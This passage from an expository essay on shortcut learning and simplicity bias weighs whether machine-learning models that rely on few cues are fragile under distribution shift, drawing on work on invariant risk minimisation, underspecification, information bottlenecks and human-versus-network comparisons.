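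Take-the-best is also less narrow than it looks, because it settles each decision on one cue but can fall back on the others. In the toy task, a version of it would behave like the either-cue rule with ties broken in favour of the top cue, and would lose nothing if that cue went missing. A network that never learned the second cue cannot fall back on it. That network is more like the single-cue rule, which came close to the best-performing methods but was never tested under a shift, because its test cases came from the same source as its training cases.

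Scarce data also doesn't explain why Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a noisy simple cue even though this made them less accurate. The networks had enough data to use the better cues, so ignoring those cues had no benefit.

### The Bayesian reply

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that simple rules sometimes beat regression but deny that ignoring information is what makes them good. Their starting point is ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* to minimise

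‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + θ‖*w*‖².

The first term is the squared error on the training data, and the second penalises large weights. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. In Bayesian terms, raising θ strengthens the prior belief that the weights are small.

Their first model assumes that the learner knows which way each cue points. As the prior strengthens, the weights shrink towards zero, but the ratios between them approach 1. The choice between two objects depends only on these ratios, so in the limit every cue counts equally and the model becomes tallying. The second model learns the directions from the data, and its prior suppresses only the overlap between cues. In the limit it treats each cue independently of the others, and with a decision rule that follows the strongest single output, it becomes take-the-best.

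Regression and the simple rules are then the two ends of one scale. Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 data sets that had made the simple rules famous, and accuracy peaked between the two ends on every data set. For the first model, this held at every training size tested, from 10 to 115 comparisons. They also reran a house-price task with ten cues, where take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons and lost to it after 100, the direction the σ²*k*/*n* formula would suggest.

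This convincingly answers the claim that ignoring evidence is an advantage in itself, but it is less convincing as practical advice. The guarantee that more information never hurts holds for a Bayesian learner whose prior matches the environment. Parpart and colleagues found the best strength for the prior by scoring many strengths on the test cases, whereas a learner has to choose one beforehand. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) warn against seeking models with low bias while forgetting variance. One of their examples is a rule that writes off any customer who has bought nothing for nine months, which is crude but requires estimating only one number.

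Both sides agree that a weak cue should have little influence when data are scarce, but they disagree about whether it should have any. The choice often makes little difference on the test cases in these studies, but it can make a large one after a shift. In the 9-to-1 linear model of gradient starvation, the model could still answer every case correctly from the weak cue when the strong one was blank. It could not have done so if the weak cue had a weight of zero.

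### Minimal sufficient representations

Information theory offers a defence of relying on few cues that doesn't depend on data being scarce. *Mutual information*, written *I*(*A*; *B*), is the number of bits by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Let *X* be the input, *Y* the label and *T* the representation that a network computes from *X* and passes to its last stage. The representation is *sufficient* if *I*(*T*; *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*), which means that *T* keeps all the information *X* contains about the label. A sufficient representation is *minimal* if no other sufficient representation has a smaller *I*(*X*; *T*), which means that it keeps as little information about the input as possible.

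Suppose that in the toy task shape always matches the label but colour matches it only 90% of the time. The label carries one bit of information. A representation that keeps only shape is sufficient to predict the label and retains one bit of the input. One that keeps both cues is also sufficient but retains 1.47 bits. The extra 0.47 bits record which objects have a colour that doesn't match the label, which doesn't help predict the label once shape is known, so the minimal sufficient representation drops colour.

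The *information bottleneck* turns this idea into an objective for training. The learner chooses how to encode inputs so as to minimise

*I*(*X*; *T*) − β *I*(*T*; *Y*),

where β sets how many bits of input a bit about the label is worth. In the example, keeping only shape scores 1 − β, keeping both cues scores 1.47 − β, keeping only colour scores 1 − 0.53β, and keeping nothing scores 0. For any β above 1, shape alone has the lowest score.

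If *T* is sufficient, the best classifier that works from *T* is as good as the best one that works from the whole input, so *T* leaves out nothing useful for predicting the label. But both mutual information terms are averages over one joint distribution of inputs and labels, so this guarantee covers only that distribution. It doesn't constrain how the network encodes an input that the distribution never produces, such as a red square in the original toy task.

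The guarantee settles little in the original task, where both cues always match the label. Shape alone, colour alone and the two together all keep exactly one bit, because each cue reveals the other, so the criterion ranks all three equally. If the squares then start arriving red, a representation that keeps only colour goes from one bit about the label to none. Retraining the last stage wouldn't help, because that stage never receives the shape.

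When the criterion does favour one cue over another, it does so based on the training data. In the 90% version, it excludes colour. This is the right decision if the paint runs out but the wrong one if the camera loses focus, because colour would still have given 90% accuracy.

### Dropping cues whose meaning changes

A single shuffled data set doesn't contain the information a learner needs to tell stable cues from unstable ones. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) propose to get it by keeping data from different places, times or instruments separate, and they call each collection an *environment*. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the link between grass and cows is unstable, which pooling the photographs would hide.

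Their small numerical example shows how a method can reject a cue that predicts very well. One cue, *X*<sub>1</sub>, is a cause of the quantity *Y*, and the other, *X*<sub>2</sub>, is an effect of it:

- *Y* = *X*<sub>1</sub> + noise with variance σ²
- *X*<sub>2</sub> = *Y* + noise with variance 1

The variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both cues gives them weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A regression on *X*<sub>1</sub> alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. This is the only useful regression whose weights stay the same.

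That constancy comes with a much larger error in the first environment, where the expected squared error is 10 with *X*<sub>1</sub> alone and 0.91 with both cues. But the narrower model keeps working if something disturbs *X*<sub>2</sub>, whereas the error of the other model can then grow without limit.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) generalises this to networks. It looks for a representation Φ on which one and the same classifier *w* is the best possible in every environment:

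minimise Σ<sub>e</sub> *R*<sup>e</sup>(*w* ∘ Φ), subject to *w* minimising *R*<sup>e</sup>(· ∘ Φ) in each environment *e*,

where *R*<sup>e</sup> is the expected loss in environment *e*. Because this is hard to solve directly, the practical version multiplies the network's output by a dummy factor fixed at 1. If a slight change to that factor would lower the loss in some environment, the representation incurs a penalty.

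Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured digits like those in Pezeshki and colleagues' test. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, but its relationship to the labels reverses in the test. Ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test. IRM used colour less, so its training accuracy was lower, at 70.8%, but it scored 66.9% on the test, close to the 73.0% that a network reached on grey versions of the test digits.

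*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues that a model trained for the best average result will use every informative cue, stable or not, and may do badly in many individual environments. In this setting, a model that ignores informative but unstable cues may be better. However, this isn't an argument for using few cues, since a model with ten stable cues would also satisfy IRM.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has proved unreliable. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee covers only linear models and requires more training environments as the number of input dimensions grows. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, with too few environments, a model can satisfy IRM's constraint using only unstable cues and still beat the best invariant model wherever those cues correlate strongly enough with the label. In a two-cue example from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization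 Capture Invariance?* (2021), a practical form of IRM relied on the unstable cue even more than ordinary training did, although the stable cue was the better predictor in every training environment.

Nobody can tell from the training environments what will stay constant in the next one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) points out that a learner without test data has to assume that something stays constant between training and test. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether the usual assumption, that causes are stable, helps in practice. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For each task, they selected the variables that clearly influence the outcome, then a wider set that included variables that arguably do.

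Models with all the variables were more accurate than models with only the causal ones in all 16 tasks, both in the training domain and in new domains. They also lost no more accuracy between domains than the causal models did. In the diabetes task, 4 of the 25 variables were clear causes, including education and former smoking, while high blood pressure was classed as an effect. Where a task had such effects, adding them to the causes improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and similar methods generally did no better than standard models limited to the causal or arguably causal variables.

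Nastl and Hardt's own simulations confirm that causal variables predict better once the shift is strong enough, as the theory predicts, but they conclude that ordinary tabular data rarely shift that much. *When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2026) offers a further explanation. Often a hidden factor affects both the inputs and the outcome, and its distribution differs between environments. An extra variable that neither causes the outcome nor results from it can still carry information about the hidden factor. Including that variable makes the relationship between the inputs and the outcome vary less between environments.

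In their experiments, boosted decision trees reached 69.9% accuracy in new environments with only the causal variables and 77.0% with all variables. A plain neural network was slightly more accurate with the middle set of variables (73.8%) than with all of them (73.3%), so more variables didn't always help.

### Shifts in simple cues

In *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) found that simple cues are safer in one respect, although the fragility case treats a network's preference for them as a danger. Their model predicts an outcome by adding a function of a simple cue *x* to a function of a complex cue *y*, giving *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*). The cue *x* is "simple" in that the learner chooses *f* from a smaller class of functions than the class it chooses *g* from. The size of a class is, roughly, the number of functions needed to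 approximate all its members to a given precision.

The standard way to bound error after a shift is to multiply the training error by ν<sub>xy</sub>, the largest factor by which any combination of cues becomes more common. Simchowitz and colleagues replace it with

test error ≤ 2(ν<sub>xy</sub> · error in *f* + ν<sub>y</sub> · total training error),

where ν<sub>y</sub> is the corresponding factor for the complex cue alone. Their main theorem is that the learner recovers *f* much more precisely than *g*, apart from an ambiguity that *g* can correct. A large shift in the simple cue therefore multiplies a small error.

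For instance, if the total error is 0.01, the error in *f* is 0.0001, ν<sub>xy</sub> is 50 and ν<sub>y</sub> is 2, then the standard bound is 0.5. The new bound is 2(0.005 + 0.02) = 0.05, a tenth as large. It is lower for the same reason that the simple decision rules succeed, which is that a model makes smaller errors about things that are easy to estimate.

In their experiments they needed a definition of simplicity that works for networks. They call one cue simpler than another if a model that has to predict from it, or predict the cue itself, generalises better when nothing shifts. Then they shifted one cue at a time:

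- In synthetic regression, the squared error rose less when the simpler input shifted.
- On Waterbirds, accuracy fell less when the mix of backgrounds changed (the simple cue) than when the mix of bird types did.
- On CelebA faces, the task was to report whether a person was bald or had big lips, or exactly one of the two. Changing the share of bald people did less harm than changing the share with big lips.
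- A simulated robot arm that pushed an object to a target coped better with unfamiliar object masses than with unfamiliar damping (resistance to motion) in its own joints.

The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence than the others because bird type is also the label, so the test compares a change in the background with a change in the labels. The result also doesn't conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that accuracy drops steeply for birds in the wrong scene, since a model can handle background shifts badly and other shifts even worse.

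A more important restriction is that the theory assumes the correct prediction for each combination of cues stays the same and only the frequencies of the combinations change. In Arjovsky and colleagues' numerical example, the best prediction from the same two cues differs between environments, so the bound doesn't apply. In its basic form, the bound also guarantees nothing for the toy task, because red squares go from never occurring to occurring often, which makes ν<sub>xy</sub> infinite.

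Within those limits, the result counts against the idea that simple cues are the main concern. The model in the theorem uses both kinds of cue and is protected because it learned the simple one accurately, so the result doesn't show that a model should use only simple cues. It also doesn't cover how often simple cues shift.

### Reasons people can check

The last defence concerns alignment more than accuracy. If a model relies on a few cues that people accept as reasons, someone can check whether those cues support the decision. A model that weighs 50 cues may be just as accurate, but few people could follow how it reached an answer. On this view, it is acceptable for the classifier to recognise a tractor by its tyre.

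People often rely on one cue when the stakes are high. Şimşek and Buckmann recall the passenger plane that lost both engines to a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport in January 2009. Whether it could glide back depended on its weight, speed and altitude, and the wind. Pilots judge this without calculating, by watching whether the destination stays still in the windshield. If it rises, the plane will fall short. The crew concluded that LaGuardia was out of reach and landed on the Hudson River. According to the copilot, later simulations showed that the plane would have crashed on the way to the airport.

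Requiring a model to use many cues because people do would therefore rest on a mistaken description of people. But the pilots' cue is good because of geometry, not because it is a single cue. On a steady glide, the point a plane is heading for stays fixed in the pilot's view while everything else drifts away from it, and this is true at any airport.

A short list of reasons can also leave out evidence that would change someone's mind. Take-the-best will rank one city as larger because it has a football team, even if every lower-ranked cue favours the other city. Someone who accepts the team as a reason could still reject the conclusion. To check the decision properly, they would have to look at the cues the model did not use.

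## The case that what counts is which cues, not how many

The pilots over New York judged their glide by one cue, and a network that recognises a hospital by the metal token in its X-rays also uses one. The pilots' cue would have worked at any airport, while the network's stops working at the next hospital. According to the third position, these cases are typical, and the number of cues a model uses predicts little about how it will cope with a shift unless we know which cues the shift will break.

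### Three cues and a vote

Suppose there are two classes and three cues. Each cue points to the right class 90% of the time, and the cues err independently. A model that takes a majority vote is right when all three cues are right (0.9³ = 0.729) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243), for an accuracy of 0.972. A model that uses a single cue has an accuracy of 0.90. The table gives the accuracies after various failures.

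| What changes after training | Majority vote | Model using only a cue that fails | Model using only a cue that stays stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.972 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One cue falls to chance | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| One cue reverses (right 10% of the time) | 0.828 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Two cues reverse but still err independently | 0.172 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Two cues reverse together as one | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

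When a single cue fails, the vote does much better than a model that relies only on that cue, as the fragility position would predict. But the last two columns both describe models with one cue, and after a reversal one scores 0.10 and the other 0.90. Once any cue has failed, the vote at best matches the model with the stable cue.

In the bottom row, two of the cues always agree, perhaps because both come from the same background. Together they always outvote the third, though they provide only one cue's worth of evidence. The model has three cues but in effect relies on a single wrong one. Even before the shift, the vote scores 0.90 rather than 0.972. Redundancy therefore depends on how many separate things would have to go wrong, which can be far fewer than the number of cues.

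A reversed cue does more damage than a useless one only because the model keeps using it as it did before the reversal. If the model learned to flip the cue, its score would return to 0.972, but learning this takes labelled examples from the new setting.

### Description length and the amount of data

The arithmetic takes the choice of cues as given. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty et al., 2026) offers a theory of how a network comes to rely on particular cues. In this theory, the amount of training data matters a great deal.

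The theory treats learning as compression. Imagine a sender who has to transmit the labels of *N* training examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit a predictive model first, and then only the information the receiver still needs to recover the labels. For a model *p*, the message has the length

*L*(*p*) + Σ −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*y*|*x*).

Here *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the sum is the number of bits needed to describe the labels using the model. A label that the model gives a probability of ½ takes one bit to describe, and one that it gives a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.01 bits.

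Some of the label cost is unavoidable, because labels are noisy, and it is the same for every model. Leaving it out gives the expected length that distinguishes one model from another:

model cost + *N* × excess data cost.

The excess data cost is the average number of extra bits per example that the model needs because its probabilities differ from the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Marty and colleagues propose that networks behave roughly like a learner that picks the model with the smallest total cost. Plotted against *N*, each model's total is a straight line that starts at its model cost and rises by its excess data cost with each example. A crude model with a low model cost therefore has the smallest total when there are few examples, and an accurate model does when there are many, however complicated it is.

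They then compare three models of data that come from several environments:

- The spurious model uses a simple unstable cue, such as a watery background, and profits from the fact that one environment is more common than the others.
- The robust model uses only stable cues, such as a bird's feathers and claws.
- The Bayes-optimal model uses everything, including signs of which environment an example comes from, which show how to read the unstable cues there. It predicts best on data like the training data but can fail in a new environment.

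A more complex model overtakes a simpler one when the bits it saves on encoding the data exceed the extra bits needed to describe the model. This happens at *N* = (difference in model description length) / (difference in excess bits per example). As an invented example, suppose the spurious model takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.5 excess bits per example, the robust model takes 600 and uses 0.1, and the Bayes-optimal model takes 3,600 and uses none. The robust model overtakes the spurious one at 500/0.4 = 1,250 examples, and the Bayes-optimal model overtakes the robust one at 3,000/0.1 = 30,000.

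Marty and colleagues call these thresholds *N*<sub>min</sub> and *N*<sub>max</sub>, and the learner settles on the stable cues only when the number of examples falls between them. Below that range it uses a narrower model and above it a wider one, and a shift can break either. The range does not always exist. If the Bayes-optimal model in the example took only 700 bits to describe, the learner would switch to it directly from the spurious model at 1,200 examples and never choose the robust model.

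This complicates the usual advice to collect more data. More varied environments lower *N*<sub>min</sub>, since they make the unstable cue a worse predictor. More data of the same kind helps up to *N*<sub>max</sub> but harms robustness beyond it, so a smaller data set would sometimes give a more robust model. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining on varied data shortens the additional description the robust model needs, because the network already encodes part of it.

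### Coloured digits with watermarks

One experiment tested the theory by training a small network to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The digit's shape was the stable cue. In one environment low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were reversed. Some pictures also had a watermark, a column of 32 binary pixels along the right edge, drawn from a bank of random patterns specific to the environment. The watermark therefore showed how to interpret the colour, though it didn't identify the digit by itself. The network had to memorise the patterns to use them, so enlarging the banks gave it more to memorise.

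The experimenters studied two set-ups in detail. The first had no watermarks, and three quarters of the pictures came from the same environment. Colour alone was therefore right 75% of the time, while shape was always right. The network relied on colour when it had few examples and on shape when it had more. In the second, the two environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself. The experimenters also flipped 15% of the labels, which capped the accuracy of shape at 85%, and gave each environment 50 watermarks. The network relied on shape with an intermediate amount of data and on the watermarks with more.

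Nobody can directly compute the length of a network's shortest description, so Marty and colleagues estimated it from how easily networks learn each cue. They trained networks on increasingly large samples in which only one cue carried information, and added up how much worse each network predicted than the fully trained one. If a network can learn a cue from a few examples, the estimated length for that cue is short.

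To find the observed switch point, they shuffled one cue at a time across the test pictures and noted the amount of data at which shuffling the new cue began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one. They repeated this for different noise levels and watermark bank sizes. The predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976. The network stopped relying on colour sooner when the colour was noisier, and it relied on shape for longer when the watermark bank was larger.

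That fit is impressive, but the theory's model costs were estimated by training the same kind of network on each cue alone. The experiment therefore shows that how fast the network learns each cue separately predicts which one it will rely on when the cues compete, but not that a description of the cues would be enough to predict this. The estimates also require training many networks from scratch, which is why the pictures and the network were so small.

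Another limit that Marty and colleagues note is that the candidate models in their comparison use disjoint sets of cues. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the real networks shifted gradually and seem to have used a bit of both cues along the way. Most real tasks also have several partly predictive cues that interact. Of the limits, disjointness matters most for the dispute over redundancy, because the candidates don't include a vote over several cues. Taken at face value, the formula suggests that a learner would never use a spare cue that doesn't improve prediction on the training data, and the information bottleneck implies the same.

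### Equal scores, different cues

In this theory, a single model is best at each amount of data. In practice, many models that use different cues often perform almost equally well, like the four rules in the toy task. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found such underspecification in models for images, language and medicine.

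They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which the unstable cue raises the score. For example, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions carry a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the picture, so the best-scoring model has to use the marks. In an underspecified task, a model with better cues would score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure selects it.

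Their genetic example fits the third position closely because it holds the number of genetic cues fixed. The task is to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so researchers cluster them and keep one variant from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that differed only in which variant represented each cluster. All did about equally well on British test subjects, who resembled the training group. The models' accuracy varied far more on subjects from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between their results on the two groups was only 0.135. A developer who picked the best model by its British score would have learned very little about how well it would do elsewhere.

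Random seeds, which set arbitrary details such as a network's starting weights, can have a similar effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three network designs. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. The records contain physiological cues, such as blood test results, and operational ones, such as the hour when staff took the blood. When the researchers shifted the hours and removed tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis, scores fell and spread out. Two networks that differed only in their seed reacted to very different degrees, and their decisions mostly changed for different patients or at different times. A version trained without timestamps scored as well as the others on ordinary test data, so the model didn't need that cue to score well.

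D'Amour and colleagues measured reliance on a cue more directly, in language models. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. Every version's ratings correlated with people's at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Some versions relied heavily on gender and others much less, though their test scores were almost the same.

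Recent models can also score almost equally on familiar data but differ on new data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model on 460 hours of clean recordings with six different seeds. On held-out speech of the same kind, the word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection of recordings they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that had done best on the familiar speech did worst. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect on gaps between groups of speakers but didn't remove it. The study doesn't identify the cues behind these differences, so it is evidence that models with equal scores can behave differently, but only indirect evidence that they rely on different cues.

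Larger models may differ somewhat less from seed to seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. The probabilities diverged early in training, then converged again in larger models but not in smaller ones. Agreement was higher for common words and function words than for rare words and content words. But agreement on next-word probabilities doesn't guarantee agreement after a shift. In the speech study, a version four times as large still varied by 2.66 points across three seeds on the unfamiliar recordings, compared with 0.06 points on the familiar ones.

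### Necessary cues and sufficient cues

Cues in language often can't be sorted into good ones and bad ones, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes a cue by the probability that it is necessary for the true label and the probability that it is sufficient for it. The earlier uses of "necessary" and "sufficient" concerned a model's output instead.

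- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else that fits the context replaced the cue.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

A director's name in a film review is low in both necessity and sufficiency, since swapping "Spielberg" for another name leaves the review as positive as it was. The word "not" can be necessary without being sufficient. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that a difference adds up to a large sum over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything.

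Joshi and colleagues call a cue spurious to the extent that it isn't sufficient to determine the label, which makes "not" spurious even though every competent reader needs it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses a stricter view, on which all simple correlations between single input features and labels are spurious in language understanding. Joshi and colleagues disagree that a model should therefore not depend on such features at all. They think the fault is using "not" while ignoring what it modifies.

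Joshi and colleagues compared a cue that matters but isn't enough to determine the answer with one that is irrelevant. They used pairs of sentences, where a model has to judge whether the second follows from the first. The relevant cue was the share of words the sentences have in common. Changing a shared word usually changes the answer, but "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" have every word in common and neither follows from the other. For the irrelevant cue, they added two exclamation marks that went with one of the labels 90% of the time. They then erased each cue from the internal representation of RoBERTa-large, a language model. Erasing word overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on the group of examples it affected most, while erasing the exclamation marks made little difference.

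Balancing the training data so that the cue no longer correlated with the label produced a similar contrast between overlap and exclamation marks. A model trained only on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. This is probably because the two kinds of pair require different knowledge. With exclamation marks, it hardly mattered which kind of pair the model had trained on.

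Necessary cues are also hard to test for. On sentence pairs with high word overlap where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% in a challenge set and 93.6% in the ordinary data. The challenge set contains constructions that are rare in the training data, such as passive sentences, so the low score reflects both reliance on overlap and difficulty with grammar.

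These results limit the third position. If the label depends on two cues jointly, a model that uses only one of them can't get it right, so the number of cues matters up to that point. The watermarks, for example, were useful only together with colour. But this sets only a minimum, and it gives no reason to add cues the task doesn't need.

### When nobody knows which cues are stable

The main objection to the third position is that its advice is hard to follow. A developer can't choose stable cues without knowing which cues will stay predictive after the next shift in the data. Invariant risk minimisation is meant to identify these cues using data from several environments, but it has proved unreliable.

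Expert knowledge also often can't settle which variables are causes. Causes are usually assumed to be stable, so Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and a medical practitioner to find the causes among their variables. In the diabetes task, they could classify 13 of the 25 variables only as arguable causes. Obesity, for instance, raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. For predicting deaths in hospital, they could name 5 clear causes and 1,440 arguable ones among 7,491 variables. Moreover, the theory guarantees only that predicting from causes minimises the largest error that any intervention on the inputs could produce, however extreme, and an actual shift may be much milder.

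Using the cues people identify as good seems to help a little, though the benefit varies. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of predicting lung cancer risk, in which a model with causal constraints did worse than an unconstrained one on familiar data but better once the correlations among the inputs changed. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) describes experiments on text in which people had marked the words that justified the label. Replacing the other words with noise lowered accuracy on familiar data by about 10% and raised it on unfamiliar data by 1.5%. In another comparison, accuracy fell by 6.2% on familiar data and by 2.3 to 5.5% on unfamiliar data.

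A cue can be hard to remove even when it is known to be bad. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a finding that reducing a model's dependence on one shortcut increases its dependence on others. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) tried to undo a visual cue's influence inside image classifiers by replacing the activity at the cue's location with activity from a matching picture that lacked the cue. This worked in early layers. In later layers, the cue's influence had spread beyond that location, and the replacement no longer reversed its effect on the prediction.

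If nobody can pick the stable cue, redundancy starts to look like insurance. Suppose one of the three cues in the earlier example is stable, and each of the other two has a 10% chance of reversing in the next setting. A developer who picks a cue at random can expect a score of 0.847. One who somehow knows the stable cue gets 0.90. What the majority vote gets depends on how the two risky cues are connected:

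| The two risky cues | Expected score of the vote |
|---|---|
| Err and reverse independently | 0.938 |
| Err independently but reverse together | 0.892 |
| Always agree, so they err and reverse together | 0.82 |

All three rows have the same number of cues and the same risk to each. If the cues are fully independent, the vote beats even a developer who knows which cue is stable, because failures are rare and the extra cues otherwise correct each other's errors. If the risky cues reverse together, the vote beats a random pick but not the stable cue. If they always agree, the vote is worse than a random pick.

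The vote's average score also obscures how badly it does in some settings. In the 10% of settings where both risky cues reverse together, the vote scores 0.172 or less, while the stable cue still scores 0.90. Someone who needs acceptable results in every setting may prefer to rely on a good guess about which cue is stable, even if the vote has a better average.

Ordinary test data can show whether two cues are wrong on the same cases, but not whether the same change would make both stop working, because neither has stopped working yet. In the kidney records, the hour of a blood test and the choice of tests that accompany it both reflect ward routine, though they look like separate cues. Most patients have a broad set of tests in the morning, while those who need closer watching have smaller sets at other hours. A change in that routine could break both cues at once. To find such links, testers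 need data in which they can break each cue separately and then both together. UrbanCars, one of the data sets Wang and Lu use, allows this for a picture's background and for an object that appears alongside the car.

Averaging several models raises the same problem of independence. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging models with equal test scores may do no better after a shift than carefully choosing one, because some of them rely on bad cues. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, studied image models that adapt to unfamiliar pictures without labels by making their own predictions more confident. Five runs on blurred photographs ended with almost the same confidence, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Averaging several adapted copies improved one model's accuracy by about two percentage points across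 many kinds of image damage. The gain was limited because copies that adapted separately tended to drift in similar directions. Averaging helped more when Shamsi and colleagues pushed the copies apart during adaptation.

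## Whether models use fewer cues than people

All three positions start from the premise that people base their decisions on more evidence than networks do. This holds for some tasks but not others, depending largely on whether people are recognising something familiar or learning something new.

People can't reliably report which cues they use, so the useful experiments give people and networks the same inputs, then remove cues or make them conflict, as in the toy task.

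### Locating sounds

Hearing provides some of the best evidence that people use more cues than models do. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly sooner than the right (the interaural time difference) and is slightly louder there (the interaural level difference). These are the main cues for judging how far to one side a sound is. The ears, head and torso also filter a sound differently depending on its direction, which adds cues to its spectrum.

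In 2025, *Robust spatial hearing beyond primary interaural cues in humans* compared listeners with networks built to locate sounds, using stimuli with or without each interaural cue. Listeners were accurate only with both cues, but still did better than chance with neither. The networks were highly accurate on sounds like those in their training but failed without the cues.

Accuracy above chance can still be low, so the remaining cues are probably a poor substitute for the main two. Still, people made some use of them and the networks did not. The study suggests simplicity bias as a possible reason. But the networks may have failed partly because sounds without the main two cues were unlike the training sounds.

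Earlier work shows how much the training sounds matter. In *Deep neural network models of sound localization*, Francl and McDermott (2020) trained networks in simulated rooms with echoes and background noise, and passed every sound through a model of human ears. They tested about 1,500 network designs and kept ten, according to *Where did that sound come from?* from MIT News.

The ten networks used cues much as people do, although nobody had fitted them to human data. They relied on time differences mainly for low-pitched sounds and on level differences mainly for high-pitched ones. They also used the ears' filtering to judge height. When Francl and McDermott substituted the filtering of someone else's ears, the networks' judgements of height generally collapsed, but their left-right judgements hardly changed. The same happens to people who wear moulds in their ears.

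Francl and McDermott then trained networks in three less natural worlds:

- Without echoes, the networks lost the precedence effect. People who hear two clicks from different places in quick succession perceive one click, at the location of the first. This helps in real rooms, where echoes arrive late and from the wrong direction.
- Without background noise, the networks differed most from people in how much they gained from hearing a wider range of frequencies.
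- With only artificial sounds that covered a narrow band of frequencies, changing the ears no longer had its usual effect. The networks had presumably never learned the ear's cues to height.

All three groups were also worse at locating sounds recorded in a real conference room. A network's use of cues therefore depends heavily on whether its training makes the easy cues unreliable. But the simulated experiments didn't remove both interaural cues, so they don't show that the naturally trained networks would have matched people in the 2025 test.

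A network can also have a useful cue but give it too little weight, which is different from having too few cues. *Seeing Sound, Hearing Sight* (2025) tested people and models on locating sounds using both images and audio. When the image was misleading or missing, people relied on what they heard. The models tended to rely on vision, and conflicting images could reduce their accuracy to chance.

### A twentieth of the pixels

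Some image classifiers need only a small fraction of a picture's pixels. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and repeatedly masked the pixels that mattered least to each network's answer until only 5% were left. One network, a ResNet18, was 95.2% accurate on whole pictures and 94.8% accurate on the remaining pixels. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 10%, the same as chance.

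Four people who tried to classify such remnants got 19.2% right. People score about 94% on the whole pictures, so the networks were using evidence that people could not use.

It is less clear that the networks used *fewer* cues than people did. The procedure selected pixels useful to a network, but no one searched for the smallest part of each picture that would be enough for a person. Finding one small subset that is enough also doesn't rule out others, as with the either-cue rule in the toy task.

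The remnants were also specific to the network that produced them. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, was 25.8% accurate on the remnants, compared with 94.8% for the first. Yet new networks trained on remnants alone came within about a percentage point of the test accuracy of networks trained on whole pictures. Carter and colleagues conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns that hold across the data set. That is plausible, but the selection procedure keeps the pixels that support the first network's answer, so the new networks may instead have learned to infer that answer from the pixels' positions.

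On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the sufficient pixels often lay near the image border and outside the object. In a photograph of a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light they were patches of sky. Whatever their number, these cues differ from the ones people would accept as reasons.

One result does link the amount of evidence to errors. On CIFAR-10, the sufficient subsets of pixels behind wrong answers were consistently smaller than those behind right answers. The networks were also less confident when wrong, but that can't explain the difference, because a less confident network should need more pixels to reach the same confidence threshold.

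### Shape against texture

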